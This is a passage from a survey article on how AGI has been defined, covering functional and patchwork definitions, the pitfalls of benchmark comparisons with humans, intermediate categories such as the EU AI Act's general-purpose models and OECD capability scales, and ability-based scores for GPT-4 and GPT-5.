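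| Original system, strong tasks split | 8 of 14 | Yes | No |
| Original system, weak tasks split | 4 of 16 | No | No |

With a 90% rule, the improved system would have to reach the standard on three more tasks. Requiring a higher share of tasks therefore makes it harder to get a system to pass by choosing a favorable task list, but a tester could still do so by dropping enough of the tasks the system does poorly.

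It is also unclear whether some tasks should be compulsory. If learning a new skill were compulsory, a system that failed at it would not qualify even if it passed the other nine of ten tasks. Morris and colleagues leave this open too. They write that a tester can show a system is not an AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. But they also accept that an AGI may have gaps, so one such task may not be enough.

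They propose solving this with a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. If a system keeps passing nearly all of them, including the new ones, any failures nobody has found are probably too specialized to matter in practice. They did not build it. Morris told Scientific American that finding the right tasks for comparing people and machines was "an active area of research".

### Why capabilities and not processes

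The DeepMind levels depend on the first principle, which excludes how a system works from the definition. The argument for it can be set out like this:

1. People can observe and measure what a system does.
2. A system's effects on the world depend on what it does.
3. There is no accepted test of whether a machine understands or is conscious.
4. A definition of AGI should be one that people can apply and that helps them anticipate its effects.
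5. Therefore, the definition should be about capabilities.

Morris and colleagues defend the first three premises more or less explicitly but leave the fourth implicit, and much of the disagreement is about the fourth. Searle could have accepted the other three without changing his mind about the Chinese room, because he wanted to know what understanding is, which a definition designed for measuring effects doesn't explain.

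The third premise counts against requiring consciousness, but not against requiring a particular architecture, which an assessor with access to the system can inspect. Morris and colleagues have a separate argument against that requirement, based on experience. Gubrud's definition required a machine to rival the brain in complexity, yet the neural networks behind today's language models succeeded without learning as people do. A definition that required a brain-like process might therefore exclude a machine that could do everything its users wanted. The networks' success is good evidence that performance doesn't depend on such a process, though it won't persuade someone who thinks general intelligence is a certain way of working.

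The second premise needs a qualification, because two systems with the same abilities can have very different effects if one is more willing to take risks or deceive people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the later DeepMind taxonomy, still focuses on what a system accomplishes but treats these tendencies as something to test separately. A highly capable system that nobody uses will also have little effect. So a system's capabilities indicate only what it could do to the world. That is still more useful to someone planning for job losses or military risks than knowing whether the machine has experiences.

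### Functional and technical AGI

In *Functional vs. Technical AGI*, Miessler (2025) takes the argument from effects further by calling an AI system a functional AGI if it can replace a knowledge worker from 2022. He describes a technical AGI as one that can apply what it has learned to challenges it has never seen, though he says he isn't qualified to define the term exactly.

Miessler's test is whether a system can do a whole job. It has to attend the training for new employees, meet its coworkers, join video calls, take instructions, write and test code, send updates to managers, and change direction when the project changes. If it can do this as well as a decent employee, Miessler thinks it doesn't matter whether it is "319 different AI models behind the scenes". Either way, a person has lost a good job or failed to get one, and about a billion people do knowledge work. He expects functional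 AGI to come first.

Setting the date at 2022 specifies which work counts, which OpenAI's charter doesn't do. Functional and technical AGI are harder to separate than their names suggest, because Miessler requires the system to cope with a workplace where tomorrow may be different from today, and a system can't do that without handling some situations it has never seen. A functional AGI would therefore need a fair amount of the ability that defines a technical one, though how much depends on how unpredictable the job is.

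This also distinguishes his 319 models from a collection of narrow programs. A chess engine, a translator and a spam filter on the same computer can do three tasks, but they can't handle a fourth. In Miessler's system, some part has to recognize the new task, divide it up, send the pieces to suitable models and notice when the result is wrong. If that works across a wide range of tasks, the whole system is general, even though each model is narrow.

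Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, develop a similar idea, which they call patchwork AGI. It applies a functional definition to a group of agents (AI programs that can take actions by themselves). They give the example of a financial report that no single agent can produce. One agent coordinates the work, another searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyze the trends. The coordinator then combines the results. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that observers could recognize a patchwork AGI when a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, over a broad enough range of cognitive domains.

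The network may also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals, organize the work, and hire humans only for narrow expert jobs or physical errands. The roles are reversed on Mechanical Turk, where humans supply all the intelligence.

Connecting the models may be a large part of the difficulty. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of teams, shows how specialists with complementary skills can form a "mosaic intelligence" that surpasses any one of them. But it treats the ability to coordinate as separate from skill at the tasks. It also cites OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents on open mathematical problems and found it hard to get them to divide the work. The agents tended to end up working independently.

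DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* agrees that testers should judge a system as a whole, including any tools and modules built into it, because developers often don't disclose the parts and the human brain has modules too. The paper acknowledges that this has awkward results. The same model will seem more intelligent with better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. And if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. At a minimum, the paper requires that people taking the same test get the same tools as the system.

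*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) objects to measuring generality by economic effects. A narrow system for discovering drugs could transform an industry without being anywhere near AGI, while a general system could be too expensive for anybody to run. This objection would be strong against a definition that counted any large effect, but it is weaker against Miessler's, because the drug-discovery system couldn't do the knowledge worker's job. Still, Miessler says the effect on people is what matters, so it is unclear why he should care whether one flexible system or a dozen narrow products put the same people out of work.

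### Passing a test by a shortcut

A system can do well on a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Mitchell told Scientific American that popular tests such as the SAT and the bar exam can't distinguish an AI that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. A person with a high score can usually do many related things, but a machine with the same score may not be able to. Chollet makes a closely related complaint, that developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more training data.

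An example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early tests suggested language models were almost as good at this as people, but that follow-up work found the ability to be brittle. The models seemed to have relied on superficial patterns.

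A defender of functional definitions can reply that more testing exposed the problem. The models' answers showed that they couldn't do what the first scores implied, so nobody had to decide whether they "really" understood other minds. On this view, a shortcut is a fault in the test, which better tests can fix. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends keeping the questions private, having outsiders check both the questions and the results, and testing each ability in several formats, so that a trick that works on multiple-choice questions fails in other formats.

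This reply is convincing about the definition. In practice, though, a tester has to think of a variation on which the shortcut fails, and may not think of one until the system has been in use for months.

### Predicting what nobody has tested

Knowing how a system works may also help to predict what it will do on tasks outside the test. Suppose two programs each get the same thousand addition problems right. One adds the numbers, and the other looks up the answers in a table of those thousand problems. Their scores don't distinguish them, but reading the code shows that the second program will fail on any problem missing from the table.

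*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a generative AI model can answer one request correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. A high average score is of limited use to users if they can't tell which tasks the system will get wrong.

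Morris and colleagues concede in a footnote to their first principle that advances in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, may make it possible to measure processes, and that such measures "may be relevant to future definitions of AGI". In 2023 they saw no practical way of doing so.

They could have conceded less, because a functional definition can accept any evidence about what a system would do, including evidence from inside it, and still make the verdict depend only on what the system can do. In the addition example, the lookup program falls short because it lacks the capability to add new numbers, and reading its code is just a quick way to find that out. The footnote allows for a larger change, in which some process might become part of the definition itself, a step toward a completeness requirement.

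Test results can support predictions about a system even when no one knows how it works inside. If a system passes 95 of 100 tasks drawn at random from a job, it will probably do well on the rest of that job. The inference fails when people use the system for something the sample didn't cover. Romero and colleagues build on a method meant to extend predictions further by rating each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as reasoning or knowledge, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A system that can handle reasoning up to level 3 will probably fail a new question that requires level 4. But two questions that look almost alike should get almost the same ratings, so this kind of method will have trouble predicting that a model gets one right and the other wrong. Examining the model's internal workings may turn out to be a better way to predict such failures.

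### Better than which people?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% on the bar exam that most US states use to license lawyers. That percentile depends on who else took the exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted the reported score of 298 out of 400 and compared it with the scores of different groups.

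| Comparison group | GPT-4's estimated percentile | Level on the DeepMind scale |
|---|---|---|
| People who took the February exam in Illinois | Close to the 90th | On the border of Expert |
| People who took the July exam in Illinois | 68th | Competent |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | Competent |
| People who passed | 48th | Just below Competent |

The February figure is high because most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. On the essays alone, Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. Elsewhere in the article, he gives the last figure in the table as the 45th percentile, which is also below the median. Any model's percentile likewise depends on which test-takers it is compared with.

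Morris and colleagues would presumably choose the people who passed, since they compare a system with adults who have the skill. One reason for this choice, according to Todd, is that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers don't hire at random for most jobs. The rule is easy to apply to law, where an exam determines who is qualified, but it is much less clear who counts as skilled at planning a trip or comforting a friend.

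*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later DeepMind paper on which Morris and Legg also worked, proposes a different comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a US high-school diploma). Few of these adults have studied law, so GPT-4's bar exam score would probably beat nearly all of theirs, though it was below the median for people who had passed.

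Romero and colleagues prefer the whole world's population as the comparison group, because AI research often samples whoever is easiest to recruit. On their scale, each level is harder than the last by a constant factor. If that factor is ten, one person in ten succeeds at level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2. Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers ask a language model to estimate how everyone would do, based on the results of existing samples and on differences in age, schooling and other traits. They checked the method by predicting the results of full samples from those of smaller groups, and report low errors for the best versions. But the smaller groups and the full samples came from the same tests, so the check can't show how well the method works for people no test has reached.

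How AI models compare with people also depends on how the people are tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 960 questions about images to people and to 20 AI models, then compared the same model answers with human answers under two conditions. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 67% right, and 13 models did better. When they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked, they got 81% right, and six models did better.

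Kang and colleagues recommend the second arrangement as the standard because it is closest to how testers treat the models. They also want researchers to report the conditions, which few do. Of 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind, 52 gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit for human participants.

A percentile can be meaningful if the tester specifies the comparison group and the test conditions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that every definition of AGI should state such choices openly, because they largely determine whether a system counts as AGI. To give a rating like "Competent AGI", a tester would have to make and defend these choices for every task on an agreed list, and no such list exists yet.

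## 2023 to 2026: Categories between narrow and general

People who had to plan for AI or write laws about it couldn't wait for an agreed list of tasks, and the old categories of narrow and general didn't help them much. Kriuk (2026) points out in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that if a language model counts as narrow because it "only does language", then almost any range of tasks can count as a single domain, but if it counts as general, it falls in the same category as a machine that could do everything a person can.

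Several writers and two official bodies have proposed alternatives to classifying AI as either narrow or general. Each of their categories measures something different, so a system can rank high on one and low on another.

### Effects on society

Transformative AI, the oldest of these categories, is defined by its effects rather than its breadth. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the term for AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI could still lack many human abilities.

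Karnofsky added three more specific conditions, any one of which would be enough. The first is AI that can do all of a scientist's work in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a transition directly, and a fairly narrow system might meet this condition. The third is AI that can do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of its wages, without help and at about the cost of hiring people.

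That last condition can be met by either most jobs or most pay, while OpenAI's charter leaves open which of the two "most" work refers to. A system that could do only an economy's office work would meet the condition if office workers earned more than half of the wages.

The general definition is harder to apply to a new product, because people usually recognize an economic revolution long after it starts. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that steam contributed little to British productivity growth before 1830.

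Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a general technology changes society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to complementary inventions.

### A long job in the open world

In a July 2023 article for MIT Technology Review, *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, DeepMind co-founder Suleyman proposed a category based on what a system can get done. He called it artificial capable intelligence, meaning AI that can achieve complicated goals in the world with little supervision. He placed it between the chat models of the time and AGI, and thought it could be as little as two years away.

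To pass his test, an AI would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods on a retail website. It would have to research what people are buying, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate a contract, arrange shipping, write the listing and run the advertising. A person could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the papers.

This tests persistence as much as skill. An AI that works for months has to be good at detecting its own mistakes, because errors add up over a long job unless it corrects them. For example, a seller who writes a bad listing can notice the poor sales and rewrite it.

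The result also depends on luck. Suppose one in a hundred new online shops would multiply its money tenfold by chance. A developer who ran 100 independent copies of a mediocre system would then have a 63% chance of at least one success to announce. A fair test would report the success rate over many attempts and compare it with the rate for people given the same money. It would also have to account for competition. If thousands of equally good AIs sold goods on the same website, they would reduce one another's profits, and a system that had passed the test might later fail it.

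Most competent adults would fail as well. As with Turing's imitation game, a pass would therefore be much better evidence than a failure.

### Five levels of breadth

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also measure generality by breadth, but propose five levels above zero. They consider the DeepMind levels a valuable starting point but object to sorting systems into just two columns, because generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property". The DeepMind table puts the chess computer Deep Blue in the same column as Siri, which sets alarms, places calls and answers questions.

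| Level | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks with a similar structure and aim | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
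| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | None |
| G.5 | Every cognitive task that humans do | None |

Proponents of categories between narrow and general AI want them for regulation. A specialized system may do serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to cause trouble across the economy, so rules for that field may be enough. A more general system can spread problems from one sector to another, and people will use it in ways its developers never considered.

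Generality is only one of four properties they grade, along with autonomy, the system's power to affect its surroundings, and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. The Waymo car scores lower than ChatGPT-3.5 on generality but higher on the other three. A more general system is therefore not necessarily more advanced or more dangerous, since a self-driving car can kill someone despite its narrow abilities.

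The scale is still coarse. G.3 ranges from a handful of domains to just short of a majority, so a model could improve for years without leaving it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could control a web browser and other tools and outranked ChatGPT-3.5 on the other three properties, yet both got G.3. The scale also lacks a fixed standard of performance. ChatGPT-3.5 could do arithmetic and write code, but not reliably, and a strict examiner might say that it hadn't mastered those domains.

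Another difficulty is that a learning method and the systems it produces can be at different levels. The method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, is at G.2, because it works for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and board games are the example that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give for that level. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that plays chess can't play Go, so each finished player is at G.1.

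### Independence from human tuning

Kriuk's "artificial adaptive intelligence", from May 2026, has little to do with the number of domains. It concerns hyperparameters, the settings that people choose because the system doesn't learn them, such as the number of layers in a neural network or the size of the adjustments it makes during training. Kriuk defines an adaptive system as one that needs no such settings from humans for each new task and still performs about as well as systems tuned for that task. Systems can meet this definition to a greater or lesser extent, and Kriuk concedes that none meets it fully. General systems would go further and form their own goals. (The similarly named "superhuman adaptable intelligence" is a proposal to replace the term AGI, not a stage before it.)

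Kriuk also redefines "narrow". A system is narrow in a given setting if a person has to modify it whenever the setting changes in a way that requires the system to change. Kriuk thus defines narrowness by the need for reprogramming, which *Generative AI vs. AGI* had treated as a symptom.

By Kriuk's definition, most foundation models, the large models that others adapt for many uses, are narrow. Kriuk thinks their breadth shows only how many tasks people can tune them for. For example, if a shop uses a language model to answer customers and then shortens its returns period, someone has to edit the model's instructions or replace the document it consults. If the shop starts selling medicines, someone may have to write new instructions or train the model further. Kriuk's definition therefore classes the model as narrow in this job, however many subjects it can discuss.

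Part of this is plausible, because companies do employ people to write prompts, choose the documents a model searches and check whether it still works after an update. Benchmark scores usually leave out that labor, and a buyer who assumes the model needs no upkeep will underestimate the work involved.

But a human clerk in the same shop would also need someone to explain the new returns policy. If that explanation counts as changing the clerk from outside, the clerk is narrow too, and so is nearly every employee. If it counts only as giving information, then a language model that reads and follows the policy has adapted itself. Kriuk's book supports both readings. Its detailed definition of adaptive intelligence accepts in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt, as a way for a system to reconfigure itself. Elsewhere, the book treats choosing a prompt template as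 human tuning.

A better rule would separate prompts that give the model information from prompts that tune it. "Customers now have 14 days to return goods" is information that any new employee would also need. If a programmer finds by trial and error that the model follows the policy only when the prompt states it twice, the repetition is tuning. Under this rule, a foundation model is narrow to the extent that it needs tuning. Finding out whether most foundation models are narrow would require experiments, and Kriuk's book, which is theoretical, reports none.

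Under Kriuk's redefinition, a program that solves one class of equations and picks its own step size can also be less narrow than a chat model that handles hundreds of subjects. Kriuk accepts this result, which is consistent with treating capability and narrowness as independent. But the redefinition reverses the usual meaning of "narrow", and "dependent" would have been a less confusing name for the property.

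Kriuk proposes an index to measure adaptivity:

α = (1 − h ÷ h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings people must choose to use the system on a task, h_max is the number for a hand-tuned specialist system, and ρ is the system's performance as a share of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, and the system needs 5 and performs 95% as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

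Kriuk calls the index crude and admits that developers could game it by fixing the settings in advance. The index also conflicts with the definition. A fixed model that needed no settings and performed 90% as well as the specialist would score 0.9, more than the system in the example. Yet Kriuk says a model that does not reconfigure itself for a new task is merely pretrained and not adaptive.

### A legal category: general-purpose AI

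Lawmakers can rely less on degrees of generality, because a company has to know whether a rule applies to it. While the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, Calderonio complained in *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that it was unclear how many tasks and capabilities an AI needed to count as general.

The final EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into various other systems. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The definition gives no number and makes no comparison with humans, so a model can legally be general-purpose without being close to AGI. Companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market must, among other things, keep technical documentation and publish a summary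 of the training data.

This is a functional definition, but "significant" and "wide" are no easier to measure than OpenAI's "most". In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a working test. A model is presumably general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text.

The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. In one of its examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations solely to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold and produces text, but it isn't general-purpose because its range of tasks is narrow. A chess program trained with as much computing power would fail the working test anyway, since it doesn't generate language or pictures.

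Meta's two smallest Llama 2 models fall on opposite sides of the threshold, although both can translate, summarize and answer questions. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Both models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the one with about 7 billion parameters took roughly 0.8 × 10²³ operations and the one with 13 billion took about 1.6 × 10²³. Only the larger of the two passes the working test.

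The Commission could still class the smaller model as general-purpose, because the test is only indicative. The underlying problem is that the threshold measures the computing power used in training, while the Act defines general-purpose models by what they can do. If developers learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computing power, more models with a wide range of uses will fall below the threshold. Chollet's ideal system, which learns a great deal from very little, would be among the most likely to fall below it. The threshold is still useful as a first filter for companies and regulators, because a developer can estimate the computing power before training begins.

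The Act also singles out the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and it gives the developer further duties, such as testing for serious dangers and reporting incidents.

### Nine separate grades

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, grades AI on scales for nine human abilities instead of sorting systems into classes. In its *Overview of current AI capabilities*, level 1 on each scale stands for problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 for every aspect of the human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, 30 experts helped develop the scales and another 25 researchers reviewed them. They relied on test results where these existed and on their own judgment elsewhere.

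The published ratings are for November 2024. The last column of the table covers GPT-4o and similar language models. GPT-4o was the OpenAI model that ChatGPT used at the time.

| Ability | Best AI of any kind | GPT-4o and similar models |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3, barely |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 1 |
| Creativity | 3 | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 |
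| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | No separate rating |
| Manipulation of objects | 2 | No separate rating |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | No separate rating |

The middle column combines ratings from different systems. The 3 for creativity is based on AlphaZero's surprising strategies, the 2 for manipulation on factory robot arms, and the 2 for problem solving on older programs that reason with explicit symbols. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1 on that scale because they were brittle and made things up. Reading the column as the profile of one system would make AI seem much more general than it was.

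The clustering at 2 and 3 is also less informative than it looks, because the experts put what AI had already achieved at the bottom of each scale and what remained at the top. The best systems were therefore bound to end up near the middle, and two abilities with the same grade may be very different distances from the human level.

Separate grades are useful for questions about particular jobs because they can show differences that a single label such as "general" can't. In 2026 the OECD compared the nine grades with what different occupations require. It found that AI came closest to meeting the requirements of routine office and administrative work, and was furthest from meeting those of jobs that depend on judgment in context, understanding people and taking responsibility.

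The OECD doesn't give AI an overall grade, but it suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This would be a severe requirement, since it includes handling objects and moving around as a robot, which Morris and colleagues leave out, and would exclude most people. The OECD describes level 5 creativity as equal to that of world-class creators, with an international bestseller as one example, and rates the general population's creativity at level 4. It acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The developers also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD published in a technical report but left out of the released set.

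The grades are out of date. The experts considered early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and found them still too brittle for level 3 in problem solving, but they left more advanced ones, such as OpenAI's o3, for the next edition. The OECD planned an update for early 2026, but its *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), published that February, still used the 2024 grades.

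### One model under six schemes

Each scheme classifies GPT-6 Astra, the model that started the argument of September 2026, differently. The classifications below apply the schemes' definitions and are not official ratings.

| Scheme | What it measures | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Effect on society | Not so far |
| Artificial capable intelligence | Success at a long job in the open world | Undecided without repeated trials |
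| Levels of generality | Number of domains | At least G.3; G.4 is arguable |
| Artificial adaptive intelligence | Independence from human tuning | Narrow wherever people have to adjust it; no index without a count |
| EU AI Act | Range of tasks, with computing power and output as a first test | General-purpose |
| OECD indicators | Nine abilities | At least 3 for language; not 5 on every scale |

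Astra is easiest to classify under the legal definition. It generates text, and it almost certainly passes the threshold for computing power, since training GPT-3 already took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. Astra can also safely be placed at G.3, because ChatGPT-3.5 reached that level years earlier. Whether it reaches G.4 depends on how an examiner counts domains and how well Astra has to perform in each.

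The OECD scales need more interpretation. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that it has passed level 2 in metacognition. The example for level 3 is a robot that has to look up how an unfamiliar door handle works or try things until the door opens, which is somewhat like working out the rules of an unexplained game. The score is little evidence about level 4 in knowledge, learning and memory, which requires a system to keep learning from its interactions with the world, because a player can master a game and remember nothing of it the next day. A language model without a robot body can't reach level 5 in manipulation.

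Astra can be both general-purpose under European law and narrow in Kriuk's sense, because the legal category depends on the range of its uses and Kriuk's depends on who adjusts it. A manager working out how many staff it will take to keep the model running needs to know who adjusts it, but a regulator deciding which companies must publish a summary of their training data does not.

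## 2025 to 2026: Definitions built from a list of human abilities

The OECD only suggested that top grades on all its scales could serve as a benchmark for general intelligence. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues used a list of ten mental abilities to define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range and strength of those abilities.

The definition compares an AI with one such adult, not with the combined knowledge of all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure a mind, not its sensors and motors. They also leave out money. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated $100 billion in profit as a mark of AGI, but a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has.

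### How psychologists arrived at the abilities

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on a century of factor analysis, a statistical method used to look for a few underlying quantities, or factors, behind many test scores.

A researcher gives many people many tests and calculates how strongly the scores on each pair of tests go together. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such tendency. Suppose four tests give these correlations. (The figures are invented.)

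| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Rotating shapes | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| General knowledge | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rotating shapes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Mazes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

People with large vocabularies tend to know a lot, and people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at mazes. A factor analysis would therefore suggest a verbal ability and a spatial one. But the verbal tests also correlate weakly with the spatial tests, so there may be a more general factor above both. In this example, a single total of the four scores accounts for 57.5% of the variation among the people tested.

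The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. He attributed this to a common factor, g, for general intelligence. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a single factor of this kind typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. In 1993, Carroll surveyed the earlier factor analyses and arranged their results on three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a path, at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests now follow this structure.

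Kevin McGrew, one of the main developers of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, worked with Hendrycks on the definition. It gives the ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth. These weights don't come from factor analysis, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the ten abilities

Each ability is worth ten points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
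|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Decide whether two series of notes are the same | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
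| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the center of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained most in reasoning. It got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, half marks for finding the rule behind a pattern, and none for adaptation. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard test of adaptation, people sort cards by an unstated rule and learn only whether each choice was right.

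GPT-4's zero for reasoning is surprising because Bubeck and colleagues had concluded in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that the model could reason. But they looked for signs of the ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues compared the model with an educated adult.

Some of the other scores also include zeros for individual skills. Both models earned all their retrieval points for producing ideas and words fluently, and none of the four available for avoiding hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. GPT-5 earned four points for vision, but none for visual reasoning, such as working out which flat pattern folds into a given cube.

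The definition consists of task descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time and reword the questions to detect whether a model has memorized the answers. But two graders may reach different totals for the same model.

In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (September 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests and notes that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions. Astra's published benchmark results can't replace those evaluations. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but this would not raise the total above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already had full marks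 for mathematics. A new score for memory storage could add up to ten points.

### One zero among ten scores

As percentages, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, which average 57. A system that scored 57 on every ability would have the same total but, unlike GPT-5, could remember some of what a user told it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but 0 on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores.

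People can have such a gap. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterward Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts and events. The gap was disabling, and he needed care for the rest of his life. Yet two years after the surgery he scored 112 on an IQ test, somewhat above the average of 100. Few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence, but a definition that demands full marks for memory storage would not count him as generally intelligent.

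Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how heavily the average penalizes imbalance. When p is 1, the result is the plain average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes imbalance more. Fourati calculates M for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. The starting figure for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the current total.

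| Value of p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the whole range | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because one of the ten scores is zero. It is 16% only because Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the calculation from breaking down. Using a thousandth instead would give 31%, and using a trillionth would give 4%. The final figure of 24% also depends on this choice.

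The method rewards improvement in a model's weakest areas. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storage and is otherwise equal to it. The successor's plain average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55%, compared with 16% for GPT-5.

Fourati also argues that 24% fits better than the plain average of 58% with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which ranged from about 10% to 18% depending on the version of the model. This is weak support, because percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable. Easier puzzles would have made 58% look like the better match.

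The choice of average doesn't affect which systems count as AGI, because a system can only average 100% by scoring 100% on every ability. It does affect how close AGI seems to be, but none of these percentages is very informative about that, because the missing points could take a few months of work or decades.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, criticizes earlier efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues', for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people. It also lists ten abilities, which it calls faculties. Eight are basic:

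- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text, movements or computer commands
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse

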